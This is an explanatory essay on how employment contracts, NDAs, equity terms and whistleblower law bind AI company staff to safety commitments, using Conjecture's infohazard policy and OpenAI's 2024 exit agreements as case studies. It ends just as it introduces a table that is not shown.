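# Employment contracts and other legal tools for holding AI staff to safety commitments

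## How a contract can bind an employee to a safety commitment

A safety commitment is a promise about how an organisation or its staff will carry out dangerous AI work. AI companies make these promises to the public, usually in a safety framework, a published document that says which risks a developer tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. Staff promise the company that they will keep research secret, follow security rules and, in some cases, never criticise the company after they leave. Employment contracts, confidentiality agreements, share grants and exit agreements make the staff's promises legally binding. But a confidentiality agreement that stops an engineer from passing a dangerous technique to a competitor can also stop her from telling a public official that her employer has ignored a danger.

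Most of the companies that develop the most capable AI models are headquartered in California, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an overview by the legal research institute LawAI. California law and US federal law therefore govern most of these contracts.

### Three promises and who can enforce them

When an employee promises her employer to keep a secret or follow a policy, the employer can enforce that promise by dismissing her or going to court. US law gives such promises great weight. LawAI explains that under the principle of freedom of contract, competent adults may usually sign away any right unless the contract would violate an important public policy.

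Companies also make promises to their staff, for instance that they will not punish anyone for reporting a danger. An employee can sue over such a promise if it is a term of her contract, but a sentence in a staff handbook is much weaker. California law presumes that either side may end a job at will unless a contract specifies otherwise. *Preserving At-Will Employment*, CalChamber's guide for employers, advises them to repeat their at-will statement wherever other wording might seem to create a more permanent relationship. A company that takes this advice can publish a no-retaliation policy and still argue that it never gave up its power to dismiss. Where a statute forbids the retaliation, the employee can sue or complain to a government agency without relying on the company's promise, and can ask for compensation or her old job back.

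A company's public promise to test a model before release is harder for an employee to use. A contract normally gives rights only to the people who made it, and an engineer whose employer skips the test is not a party to any contract about testing. California's courts have also largely ruled out a wrongful dismissal claim if the company fires her for objecting. In a 1994 case, *Turner v. Anheuser-Busch*, an employee claimed that the company had forced him out after he complained about breaches of its operating practices and its union agreements. He lost because he could not name a statute or constitutional provision that his treatment had undermined. The court wrote that a wrongful discharge claim is "not a vehicle for enforcement of an employer's internal policies", a passage that the California Supreme Court repeated in *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co* (1998). A safety framework that no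 law requires would very probably count as an internal policy in this sense, even if the company had announced it publicly.

Public authorities can do a little more, because a false statement about testing may break a general law against fraud. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose evaluators find that a new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, releases the model and publicly misrepresents the test results. Bullock and Arnold write that a prosecutor might successfully bring charges after a disaster, because some US criminal laws are very broad, but they consider it highly uncertain whether the company has done anything illegal.

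### The documents, from hiring to departure

The offer letter and employment terms usually establish that the job is at will. Under California law, either side may end a job that has no fixed term (Justia, *CA Labor Code § 2922*, 2024). The employer doesn't need a good reason, but it may not act for an unlawful one. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Termination of Employment* notes that the parties can agree to different terms, and that union contracts often include them. Britain, where Google DeepMind is based, has no at-will rule.

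Employers present a confidentiality agreement, also called a nondisclosure agreement or NDA, with the job offer or soon after it. The law firm Orrick observes in *Whistleblower’s Ability to Breach Confidentiality Agreement* (2017) that employers commonly make signing one a condition of employment for anyone whose work gives access to sensitive information. The agreement defines what is confidential, which can include test results, internal disputes and release plans as well as valuable technical methods. LawAI adds that a company may choose very broad wording out of caution, even if it does not want to silence anyone. An employee can refuse to sign and give up the job, but few seriously consider this while filling in hiring forms.

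Employment terms also tend to require staff to follow company policies, including ones management has not yet written. A company can therefore add a duty, such as clearing every publication with a security team or keeping a research method inside one group, without collecting new signatures. The company has a reason to discipline an employee who breaks the policy, but after *Turner*, an employee who sees managers break it has no wrongful-discharge claim on that ground alone.

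Many AI companies pay partly in equity, meaning shares or share-like units that an employee earns in stages over several years. The part she has already earned is called vested equity, and she normally forfeits the rest if she leaves or loses her job. The grant may set other conditions, such as letting the company buy units back or decide who may sell shares that are not publicly traded. These conditions can matter more than salary to an early employee of a company that has since multiplied in value.

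The last document is the exit agreement, in which the company offers a departing employee money or equity, and she releases it from legal claims and often takes on new duties. The agreement may include a non-disparagement clause, which forbids her to criticize the company even on the basis of public facts. Her bargaining position is worse than it was on her first day if the company can threaten to take away something she has already earned. Until May 2024, for example, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign or lose their vested equity.

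### Sanctions

Dismissal is the quickest sanction, and the employer can impose it without going to court. Managers decide whether an employee broke a rule, and in an at-will job they do not have to prove it. Similarly, if the terms of an equity grant let the company cancel units, it can do so without going to court, and the former employee must sue to get them back.

Other sanctions require a court. An injunction is a court order to do or not do something, in this setting usually to keep quiet. Damages are money that compensates the employer for its loss. The employer can seek either if an employee breaches the confidentiality agreement. It may also have a separate claim under trade-secret law, which carries heavier penalties.

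GovInfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the official text of the federal statute, defines a trade secret as business, scientific or technical information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out. A model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, easily fit this definition. Knowledge that an employee carries only in her head can also qualify, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western states. A confidentiality agreement strengthens the employer's case because it helps to show that the company took reasonable measures, and because it creates the duty of secrecy that makes an unauthorised disclosure "misappropriation", the statute's word for the wrong.

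A court that finds actual or threatened misappropriation may order the employee not to disclose the secret, but it cannot bar her from taking another job. It may award the owner's losses and any further gain from the disclosure. If she acted wilfully and maliciously, it may add up to twice that amount, plus legal fees. Stealing a trade secret for somebody else's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner, is also a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The maximum is fifteen years if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. These crimes are a poor fit for an engineer who warns an official about a danger, since she is not trying to enrich anyone or help a foreign state, but the civil claim does not require either aim.

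### Limits on the employer's power

Courts make an exception to at-will employment when a dismissal violates public policy. Richard Green inspected aircraft parts for Ralee Engineering, and over about two years he told managers and the company's president that Ralee was shipping parts that had failed inspection. In March 1991 the company shut down the night shift, citing a fall in orders. It dismissed Green but kept several other night-shift inspectors, some with less experience. Ralee argued that it could lawfully have fired him for his complaints because no statute specifically prohibited its shipping practices. The California Supreme Court disagreed and let his case go ahead, because federal aviation-safety regulations, which rested on a statute, could be the source of that public policy.

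Like the employee in *Turner*, Green told his managers that the company was breaking its rules, but Green could point to a safety regulation. Advocate's *Wrongful termination in violation of public policy*, an article for lawyers, lists the other conditions: the policy must benefit the public at large, be substantial and fundamental, and have been well established at the time of the dismissal. An engineer whose company releases a model that failed a safety test has no equivalent of the aviation rules Green relied on, and a law passed a year after her dismissal will not help her.

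Judges may also decline to enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy. Charles Erhart, an employee of BofI Federal Bank, copied internal audit reports and customers' account details and gave confidential information to several recipients, including the federal government and his mother. The bank relied on his confidentiality agreement, but in *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017) the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California let seven of the thirteen defences at issue go forward. According to the law firm Littler, the judge weighed the freedom to make contracts, the protection of trade secrets and the privacy of the bank's customers against the public interest in having workers report unlawful acts without fear. For reports to the government, the policy of protecting whistleblowers "clearly outweighs" the interest in enforcing the agreement, in the court's words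 as quoted in the National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud*. Disclosures to the press did not get the same protection, according to a summary on the legal site JD Supra.

The law is clearer about disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets. An SEC rule forbids companies from enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to impede communication with the agency. For other disclosures, an employee has to guess how a judge will balance the competing interests. Bullock and Arnold argue that this uncertainty accounts for much of employees' silence, because the prospect of a lawsuit can deter a person who would have won it.

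The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses part of this problem. Its text, published by GovInfo, makes a person immune from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade-secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing that is sealed from public view. According to the law firm Troutman, the drafters wanted to stop employers from threatening whistleblowers with suits for trade-secret theft. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 Pennsylvania case in which a manager who had lost her job sued for discrimination, and her former employer countersued because she had shown company secrets to her attorney. The court held that the immunity covered her.

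Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that does, in any contract with an employee or contractor about confidential information. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover the extra damages or its legal fees from that person. The immunity removes liability under trade-secret law, but its text does not cover a claim for breach of the confidentiality agreement or a dismissal.

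### California Labor Code section 1102.5 and its gap

LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code the most important existing protection for staff at the leading AI companies. Under the text in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024), an employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing information to a government or law enforcement agency, to a person with authority over her, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not retaliate because it believes she might make such a disclosure or because she refuses to take part in an unlawful act, and it may not adopt a policy that prevents these disclosures. An employer that retaliates owes the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, on top of other remedies, and a court can order it to pay her legal fees.

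These protections apply only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that her report discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. She can be wrong about the law as long as her belief was reasonable. If she knows that the danger breaks no law, the section does not protect her, however grave the danger is. *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a staff notice from the state university CSU Dominguez Hills, also lists unsafe working conditions as something an employee may report, but only those that affect the safety and health of employees, so it does not cover a model that could help a stranger build a weapon.

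Other legislatures have set different limits. Illinois protects any employee who discloses information that she believes in good faith relates to an activity of her employer that poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety. Federal law protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions, but no federal statute does the same for private-sector employees in general.

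Section 1102.5(g) also makes an exception for an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade-secret information. An employee who reports a real crime to the proper agency and attaches secret technical material may therefore be immune from a trade-secret suit under the federal act while her employer argues that it was free to dismiss her. The ban on gagging policies also does not mention contracts. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that SB 53, a 2025 California law on advanced AI, by contrast expressly covers contracts that block reports of catastrophic risk.

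### An engineer with a warning

Suppose an engineer at a California AI company runs an internal test and finds that a new model gives useful help with making a biological weapon once a user has bypassed its safeguards. The company decides to release the model anyway, and no law forbids the release. The engineer is employed at will and has signed a confidentiality agreement. This example leaves SB 53 aside and applies only the general rules.

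She can tell her manager and any colleague whose work entitles them to see the results. A promise not to disclose information outside the company does not stop her from discussing it internally, although a company policy may restrict which teams she can talk to. The conversation is lawful, but the company can dismiss her for it. Section 1102.5 does not apply, because she has no reason to believe that anyone is violating a law. She also has no statute or regulation on which to base a claim like Green's.

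She may also consult her own lawyer. If she suspects that the release might break a law, she can give the lawyer the test results in confidence to investigate, and the federal immunity protects her from a trade-secret claim even if the lawyer finds no violation. If she is sure that no law is at stake and only wants advice on how to raise the alarm, the immunity does not cover sharing the results. In that case she can describe her contract and her worry but leave out the technical detail.

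Telling a government official is risky because the federal immunity and section 1102.5 both require a suspected violation of law. Without one, the company could dismiss her and sue for breach of the agreement, and it could add a trade-secret claim if the results qualified as a trade secret. She could ask the court to refuse enforcement on grounds of public policy, and a judge might well sympathise with a confidential report about a biological weapon. But the court in *Erhart* protected reports of unlawful acts, and she would learn whether its reasoning also covered reports of lawful acts only after the company had sued her.

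No general rule protects an employee who goes to a journalist, a rival developer or the public. Restricting these disclosures has a safety rationale as well as a commercial one, because publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. LawAI raises this risk as an objection to whistleblower laws that protect every kind of disclosure.

Her position would change if the company had also told investors that the model passed the test. She might then have reasonable cause to suspect securities fraud, and she could report it in confidence to the SEC. The SEC's rule would bar the company from using the confidentiality agreement to stop her, and the federal immunity would cover any trade secrets in her report. Section 1102.5 would forbid the company to fire her for the report, unless the company could show that her disclosure fell within the trade-secret exception in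 subdivision (g).

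## Conjecture's secrecy policy for dangerous research

In 2022 Conjecture, a London start-up, adopted a secrecy rule for its staff out of concern about spreading dangerous techniques. It sorted research projects by how freely people could discuss them, asked employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements that restated the rule, and promised to dismiss anyone who deliberately broke it.

The policy is no longer in use. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, the chief executive, announced that Conjecture was closing, and he moved to ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. But the company had published all of the policy except its computer-security procedures, so outsiders can still see in detail how it meant to make staff follow a safety rule.

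### Why an alignment company wanted secrets

Conjecture mainly did alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A researcher who works out why a model behaves as it does may also see how to train a more capable one, and Conjecture was certain that some of its projects would produce such insights. If a less cautious company learned of one of these insights, it might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person, before anyone knew how to control it.

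Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy*, a public post, set out the rule and the reasons for it. An infohazard is information whose spread could cause harm, but the policy covered only information that could speed up progress towards AGI. The obvious examples were new code, techniques or theories for training neural networks faster. Staff also could not reveal that Conjecture had used an already published technique for faster training, or even that it was interested in one, because outsiders might then pay the technique more attention. The policy expressly excluded information that was merely bad for the company's reputation, so an employee who told a friend that the managers were incompetent would not have broken it, though they might have broken some other duty.

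### The arithmetic of thirty people

Conjecture argued that it could not simply trust everyone in the company with everything, because a secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it. Suppose that each of *n* people keeps every secret with probability *p*, and that what one person does has no bearing on what the others do. The probability that all of them keep every secret is then *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

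P(nobody leaks) = *p*ⁿ

Conjecture worked this out for 30 people. The table below also applies the formula to a project team of five.

| Chance that one person keeps every secret | Chance that all 5 do | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 95% | 77% | 21% |
| 90% | 59% | 4% |

The percentages in the left-hand column are illustrations. Conjecture offered no data on how often its staff, or anybody else's, let secrets slip.

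The formula also assumes that people leak independently of one another. But colleagues attend the same training and pick up the same habits, so they are likely to be careful or careless together. If either everybody keeps the secrets or everybody leaks, the chance that all 30 stay silent is the same as the chance for one person, which is 95% in the middle row instead of 21%. At the opposite extreme, if no two people ever leak together and each of the 30 has a 1% chance of leaking, there is a 30% chance that somebody leaks and a 70% chance that nobody does. The top row is therefore still fairly reliable, since the true figure must lie between 70% and 99%, but the middle row may be far off, because with a 5% chance of a leak per person the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

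Assuming that everyone is equally reliable obscures how much one unreliable person raises the risk of a leak. If 30 people each keep secrets with probability 99%, the chance that nobody leaks is 74%. If one of them does so with probability 50% instead, that chance falls to 37%.

Conjecture split the company into small groups, each of which knew only its own secret. If there are six projects with five people each, and each person has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that all 30 do so is still 21%, so the company should still expect a leak somewhere. But each secret has a 77% chance of being kept, and a careless researcher can give away only one project. This calculation leaves out the one person whom the policy required to know every secret.

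### Secret, private and public

Leahy himself was the "appointed infohazard coordinator". He and the project's leader chose one of three secrecy levels for each new project. A secret project had a precise list of people who knew about it, which could include outsiders, and only they could discuss it. A private project was open to named groups, such as the whole of Conjecture, or Conjecture and one other alignment organisation. Staff could talk about a public project with anyone, although the company still asked for some discretion.

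Every secret or private project had an access document, which recorded who knew about it and which details they could share more widely. For a secret project, everyone who knew the secret had to agree in writing to each shareable detail, and everything else about the project stayed secret. Members could tell colleagues that they were working on a secret project, but nothing more. Staff were also supposed to avoid discussing secret and private projects in writing where possible.

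Making a project secret required much less agreement than opening it up. Anyone could ask for secrecy, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. A project could move from secret to private only if every member and the coordinator consented. To make private information public, every member had to agree and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy, and it named the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as candidates.

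The difference was deliberate, because a company can publish a secret later but cannot take back something it has published. Conjecture applied the same caution to chance meetings. In one of its examples, an employee is having coffee with someone who mentions an exciting idea related to the employee's secret project. Even though the two may not get another chance to talk, the employee must say nothing about the project until the other person has gone through the approval process.

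### Enforcement

Conjecture asked all present and future employees and interns to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Anyone who intentionally broke the policy, whether a senior manager or junior staff, would be dismissed immediately. The coordinator decided whether a breach was intentional and had to be open about the decision with everyone who already knew the secret. If Leahy himself was suspected of a breach, his co-founder Gabriel Alfour would decide, and the company might bring in outside reviewers.

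Conjecture treated mistakes differently and promised particular leniency in the first few months. An employee who realised after a conversation that they had said too much was to tell the project leader and the coordinator as soon as possible, before going back to the people who had heard it. This makes sense for a company that expected most leaks to be accidents, because people who fear for their jobs hide their mistakes. The threat of dismissal therefore applied mainly to deliberate leaks, which worried the company less. Conjecture relied on small teams and access lists to guard against accidents, and neither requires a contract.

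The nondisclosure agreement matters more after someone leaves, because the company can no longer dismiss them but can still sue over a contract that outlasts the job. The policy was weaker for outside collaborators. It applied to them, but its clause on nondisclosure agreements mentioned only employees and interns. Conjecture acknowledged that trust between organisations rested mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation would be "forever tarnished", and thought this was enough because alignment was a small field. That threat would do little to stop someone who leaked anonymously or no longer wanted to work in the field.

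### One person as rule-setter and judge

Leahy helped decide what was secret, could veto any new name on an access list, and judged whether a leak was deliberate. Conjecture defended this arrangement by saying that his own reputation would be at stake. But only members of the secret project could see how he had reached a verdict, and they worked for him. The rest of the alignment field, whose good opinion was supposed to restrain him, would have had to rely on the word of these members, whom the policy forbade to discuss anything connected with the project.

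Alfour took over as judge only if Leahy was the suspected leaker. If an employee leaked information because it showed that Leahy was running a project recklessly, Leahy would still have judged the case.

Employment law would at first have given Conjecture's staff little protection against dismissal. In Britain an employer normally needs a fair reason and a fair procedure to dismiss someone, but in 2022 this protection began only after two years in the job. Conjecture was a few months old when it adopted the policy, so none of its staff could have worked there long enough to qualify.

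One commenter on the post objected that a chief executive who alone knows every secret has nobody to discuss the company's whole strategy with, and suggested that two people should know everything. Critics of Conjecture wrote in 2023 that the policy hid so much of the company's work from employees that they could not tell whether the work was making AI more dangerous. This seems to me the more serious objection for a safety rule, because colleagues are often the only people who can notice that a project has gone wrong.

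### The unanimity rule

Another reader pointed out that the more people knew a secret, the harder it was to make it less secret, since each had a veto. If each member of a project has an independent 90% chance of approving a proposal, a team of five agrees unanimously 59% of the time and a team of ten 35%. The first commenter disliked consensus for any organisation that has to move fast, and expected the consultation with outsiders to take months rather than the days staff had planned for. He suggested giving the decision to one person, perhaps with a veto for any group above a certain size.

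His proposal would speed up publication, but it would also give the coordinator more power if he made the decision. The unanimity rule also had a drawback for safety. As Conjecture itself stressed, alignment researchers need to share results to check and build on them, and a single nervous colleague could hold back a useful safety result indefinitely.

### Proving a leak and its harm

A leaked idea can be harder to trace than a stolen file, which may leave evidence on a computer, because an employee can pass the idea on from memory and two researchers can have the same idea independently. In one of Conjecture's examples, an employee hears a stranger at a conference talking publicly about something very similar to a secret project. The stranger may have heard about it from one of the employee's colleagues or come up with it alone. The company could use the access document to see whom to question,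 but not to find out who had talked. It would also have few records to check, because employees habitually keep secrets out of writing.

Harm is even harder to prove. Conjecture feared that a leak would expose everyone to dangerous AI sooner, and damages don't usually cover that kind of loss. A court would struggle to estimate how many weeks sooner AGI would arrive because of a leaked training technique, or how much money Conjecture should receive for them. An injunction would help only if the company discovered the plan to leak in time. Dismissal on the coordinator's verdict required no proof of harm, so it was the sanction most likely to be used in practice.

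### Telling an authority

The published policy contains no exception for reports to a regulator, the police or a lawyer. It includes a promise that nobody will lose their job for raising a concern in good faith, unless they have shared something particularly egregious. This promise does not mention outside recipients, and it appears in a passage that encourages staff to admit mistakes so that the company can improve its rules. An employee who wanted to tell an official about a secret project could have proposed adding the official to the access list. That would have meant informing every project member first, and Leahy could have refused.

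British law fills part of this gap. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void if it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, a report for which the law bars retaliation. The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including a likely danger to someone's health or safety. Unlike section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, the Act does not require a worker who reports such a danger to suspect a breach of law. It protects workers from their first day. It sets stricter conditions for telling the press or the public than for telling the employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. An unpaid intern or outside collaborator may not count as a worker under the Act.

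A new employee who read only the policy would not have known any of this. Conjecture could have told them in one sentence that the agreement did not restrict lawful reports to authorities, without making it any easier to pass a training technique to a rival.

### What became of the policy

The copy of Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) on the company's website is dated July. Four months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported in *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, that the policy bound all employees. They had hoped that other organisations would adopt similar rules. Many people had praised the idea, but no other organisation had publicly committed to it, and Leahy and colleagues knew of only one that had done so privately.

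Around the same time, Conjecture changed its research programme to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in humanlike steps. It withheld details of the plan under the infohazard policy, and outside researchers complained that they could not judge whether the plan was any good. Critics suggested that if the company really thought the details were dangerous, it should show them to a small group of trusted researchers.

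There seems to be no public record of a dismissal or lawsuit under the policy. Staff may have kept the secrets, leaks may have gone unnoticed, or the company may have dealt with them quietly. It is also unclear who, if anyone, can enforce the nondisclosure agreements once Conjecture has closed. A duty of confidence can outlast a job, but only someone who holds the company's rights can sue over a breach.

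### Publication rules at other laboratories

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had adopted a broader secrecy policy in 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most of its new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Like Conjecture, he worried that alignment work might reveal ways to make AI more capable. He also argued that researchers think more freely if they do not have to consider at every step whether an idea would be safe to publish.

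Secrecy at MIRI also caused problems inside the institute. Jessica Taylor, a researcher who left in 2017, later wrote that she and her colleagues were told not to ask what the others were working on, because even the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. MIRI has since moved away from the research that the 2018 policy protected. In 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed to meet its hopes, and in 2024 it made policy work and public communication its priorities, both of which depend on publishing.

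Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said it decides case by case what research to publish. It considers no research area automatically safe to publish, weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. In 2023 it added that it generally does not publish its work on capabilities. It does not appear to have made the review procedure public, so outsiders cannot tell who makes the decision or what happens to an employee who ignores it.

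Staff who publish without the approval such a rule requires can lose their jobs, but the employer may refuse approval for reasons unrelated to safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, largely to protect its competitive position. One employee told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival, although a person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers about security flaws. Conjecture's policy would not have justified blocking a paper for that reason, because it excluded reputational hazards from the start.

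## OpenAI's exit agreements and the threat to vested equity

Unlike Conjecture, which told its staff about the secrecy rule while they worked there, OpenAI presented its harshest terms to people who were leaving. Until May 2024 it asked departing employees to sign a general release, a contract giving up their legal claims against the company. The release also forbade them to disparage OpenAI or reveal what they had signed. Anyone who refused risked losing their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

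These terms did little to keep dangerous techniques secret, because staff had already signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined, and it stayed in force after they left. The exit agreement mainly added a ban on criticism.

### What departing staff had to sign

An employee who resigned received a letter and a release. In the 2024 version, OpenAI (2024) told her she had to sign a release within 60 days to keep her vested units, but the one it sent her lapsed if she did not sign within seven days. In return for signing, she kept the units and received nothing else.

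She gave up every claim arising from her employment that the law allows a person to give up, including claims she did not yet know she had. The waiver expressly covered retaliation and whistleblowing claims, so if OpenAI had punished her for warning about safety, she could no longer sue over it.

The non-disparagement clause covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party, if a departing employee made them in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". It also covered statements about the company's officers, directors and investors. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. An engineer who wrote that OpenAI had cut its safety tests short could argue that she meant to inform the public and not to harm anyone, but she would have to persuade an arbitrator.

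Another paragraph required her to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever". She could share them with her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant, spouse or partner, parents and children, but OpenAI could hold her liable if any of them disclosed the terms. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story, reported that even acknowledging the agreement was a breach (quoted in Willison, 2024). Read strictly, the paragraph covered only the terms, but a former employee who explained that she was not allowed to criticise OpenAI would have revealed one of them. Outsiders could easily mistake former employees' silence for a lack of complaints.

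The release still allowed her to file a charge with any state or federal agency, give it information and take part in its investigations, but she had to give up any money she might receive as a result. She also kept the labour-law rights that no contract can remove, such as the right to act together with colleagues over working conditions. The release made no exception for speaking to journalists, foreign governments or independent safety researchers.

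### How OpenAI could cancel vested equity

OpenAI's staff held their units through Aestas Management Company, which held an interest in Aestas, LLC. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of a grant normally vested after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years. Most people in the technology industry regard vested equity as theirs, much like salary already paid.

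Under the Aestas agreement, a member who left and did not deliver a general release within 60 days would have her units "cancelled and reduced to zero", effective from the day she left. The company decided whether she had properly delivered the release.

Refusing to sign put an employee's equity in more immediate danger than signing and later criticising the company. If she signed and then spoke out, the release entitled OpenAI to take back her equity and claim damages, but only after it had established a breach before a private arbitrator in San Francisco. The loser would pay the winner's legal fees. With a week to decide, an employee had a strong reason to sign first and worry about the clause later.

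OpenAI also controlled sales of the units. The units had no public market, and members could not transfer them without consent. Staff could usually sell them only at a tender offer, an occasional event at which OpenAI let investors buy units from current and former employees. According to *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a review that draws on Piper's reporting, when one employee pushed back, OpenAI stopped warning that it might cancel his units and warned instead that it would exclude him from future tender offers. He would still own the units but might never be able to sell them.

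### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* (2024), an earlier post by Mowshowitz, quotes him as saying he left because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence. He would not sign the release and expected to lose his equity.

The same post puts that equity at 85% of Kokotajlo's family's net worth, based on his own rough estimate. The New York Times later reported a value of about $1.7 million. Both figures are uncertain because the value of units in a private company depends on when their owner can sell them and at what price.

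Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI, so he could not publish the company's secrets. But he had never promised to hide the terms of his departure. Unlike people who signed the non-disparagement agreement, he could say openly that OpenAI had asked him for one and that he had refused.

Mowshowitz writes that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed the exit agreement, which is probably a slight exaggeration. Three other former employees, Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger, were also free of the agreement because they had either refused it or never received it.

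### Disclosure and retreat

Vox published Piper's first report on 17 May 2024. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a public post. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he had not known about it.

Mowshowitz finds this implausible. Altman had signed the 2023 documents that contained the power to cancel units. The exit letter carried the names of Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, and Jason Kwon, then general counsel, and the release had a signature line for Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Chief executives do sign long documents without reading every clause, so Altman's signature does not prove that he knew. The company's timeline is harder to excuse, because OpenAI said that it had noticed the problem in February and begun to fix it in April,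 yet Piper obtained exit papers from as late as 29 April that still had the old wording.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a letter quoted by NBC Los Angeles that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI kept this promise, Kokotajlo did not lose his equity. The company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones, except where OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees.

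The legal force of these messages was uncertain. Some recipients were told only that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, and Mowshowitz objects that a company can change its intentions. He also doubts that the message was binding, since the former staff gave nothing in return for it. The release could be amended only in a document that both sides had signed. Still, a company can usually waive a right that exists for its own benefit. If a former employee relied on the message and then criticised OpenAI, a court or arbitrator would probably not let the company enforce the agreement.

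OpenAI still controlled tender offers. In June, Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) described former employees' concern about this control and quoted terms that referred to company policies "as determined by OpenAI". Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI could block a former employee's sales if it decided that she had broken a company policy. Later that month, CNBC reported that OpenAI would treat current and former employees alike in future sales.

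Bullock and Arnold add that OpenAI's retreat did not change the law, so any other AI company could still offer its staff the same terms, and OpenAI could do so again.

### Counting the people who may have signed

About a week after the release messages, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post by outside researchers on the forum LessWrong, listed former employees who might still have to keep silent. It estimated that over 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements. Only five had publicly reported being released. The list included people who had gone on to work in government AI safety institutes and independent testing organisations, where an undisclosed promise not to criticise OpenAI could be a conflict of interest.

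The researchers borrowed the word "canary" from internet companies that post a notice saying they have received no secret demand for customer data. If one arrives, the company takes the notice down, and readers can guess why. The researchers invited former OpenAI staff to state publicly that no such agreement restricted them. As more people did so, the silence of the others would more strongly suggest that they were restricted.

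The figure of 500 is an upper limit based on a rough list, not a count of signatures. The researchers assumed that most people who left had signed because the pressure to sign was so great. They soon had to correct some of their most prominent examples, after Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute reported that they had never signed.

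The figure of five, by contrast, is too low because it includes only people who announced their release. A former employee who had left before OpenAI granted equity explained in a comment why others might not have announced theirs. The message he received freed him from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation clauses but did not mention the duty to keep the agreement secret. He feared that announcing his release would breach that duty, so he asked the company for permission, which it gave. People who left after 2019 seem to have received broader wording. Another forum user knew roughly six former employees and later heard from all of them that OpenAI had released them. The true number was certainly well above five, but how far above is unknown.

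### The price of speaking

Suppose that a former employee has signed the release and holds vested units worth $2 million. She is considering an article that criticises OpenAI's safety testing, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will cost her the units. Her expected loss, the average over many people in the same position, is

10% × $2,000,000 = $200,000

By keeping quiet, she avoids an expected loss of $200,000, before legal costs. She need not think OpenAI has a strong case to put her chance of losing at 10%. She only has to think there is a one-in-five chance that the company will act against her and a one-in-two chance that the arbitrator will then side with it.

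Legal fees add to this. Suppose each side would spend $200,000 on lawyers. If she wins, OpenAI pays her fees. If she loses, she pays both bills, or $400,000. A 10% chance of losing adds $40,000, so the expected cost of the article rises to $240,000. This excludes damages, which the release did not cap.

An average also understates the risk for someone with most of her wealth in the units. Losing $2 million is far worse for a person with $2.4 million than for one with $50 million. Economists often model this by assuming that each halving of a person's wealth is equally bad for her. The table applies that assumption to an employee whose units make up 85% of her wealth, the proportion reported for Kokotajlo, and ignores legal fees.

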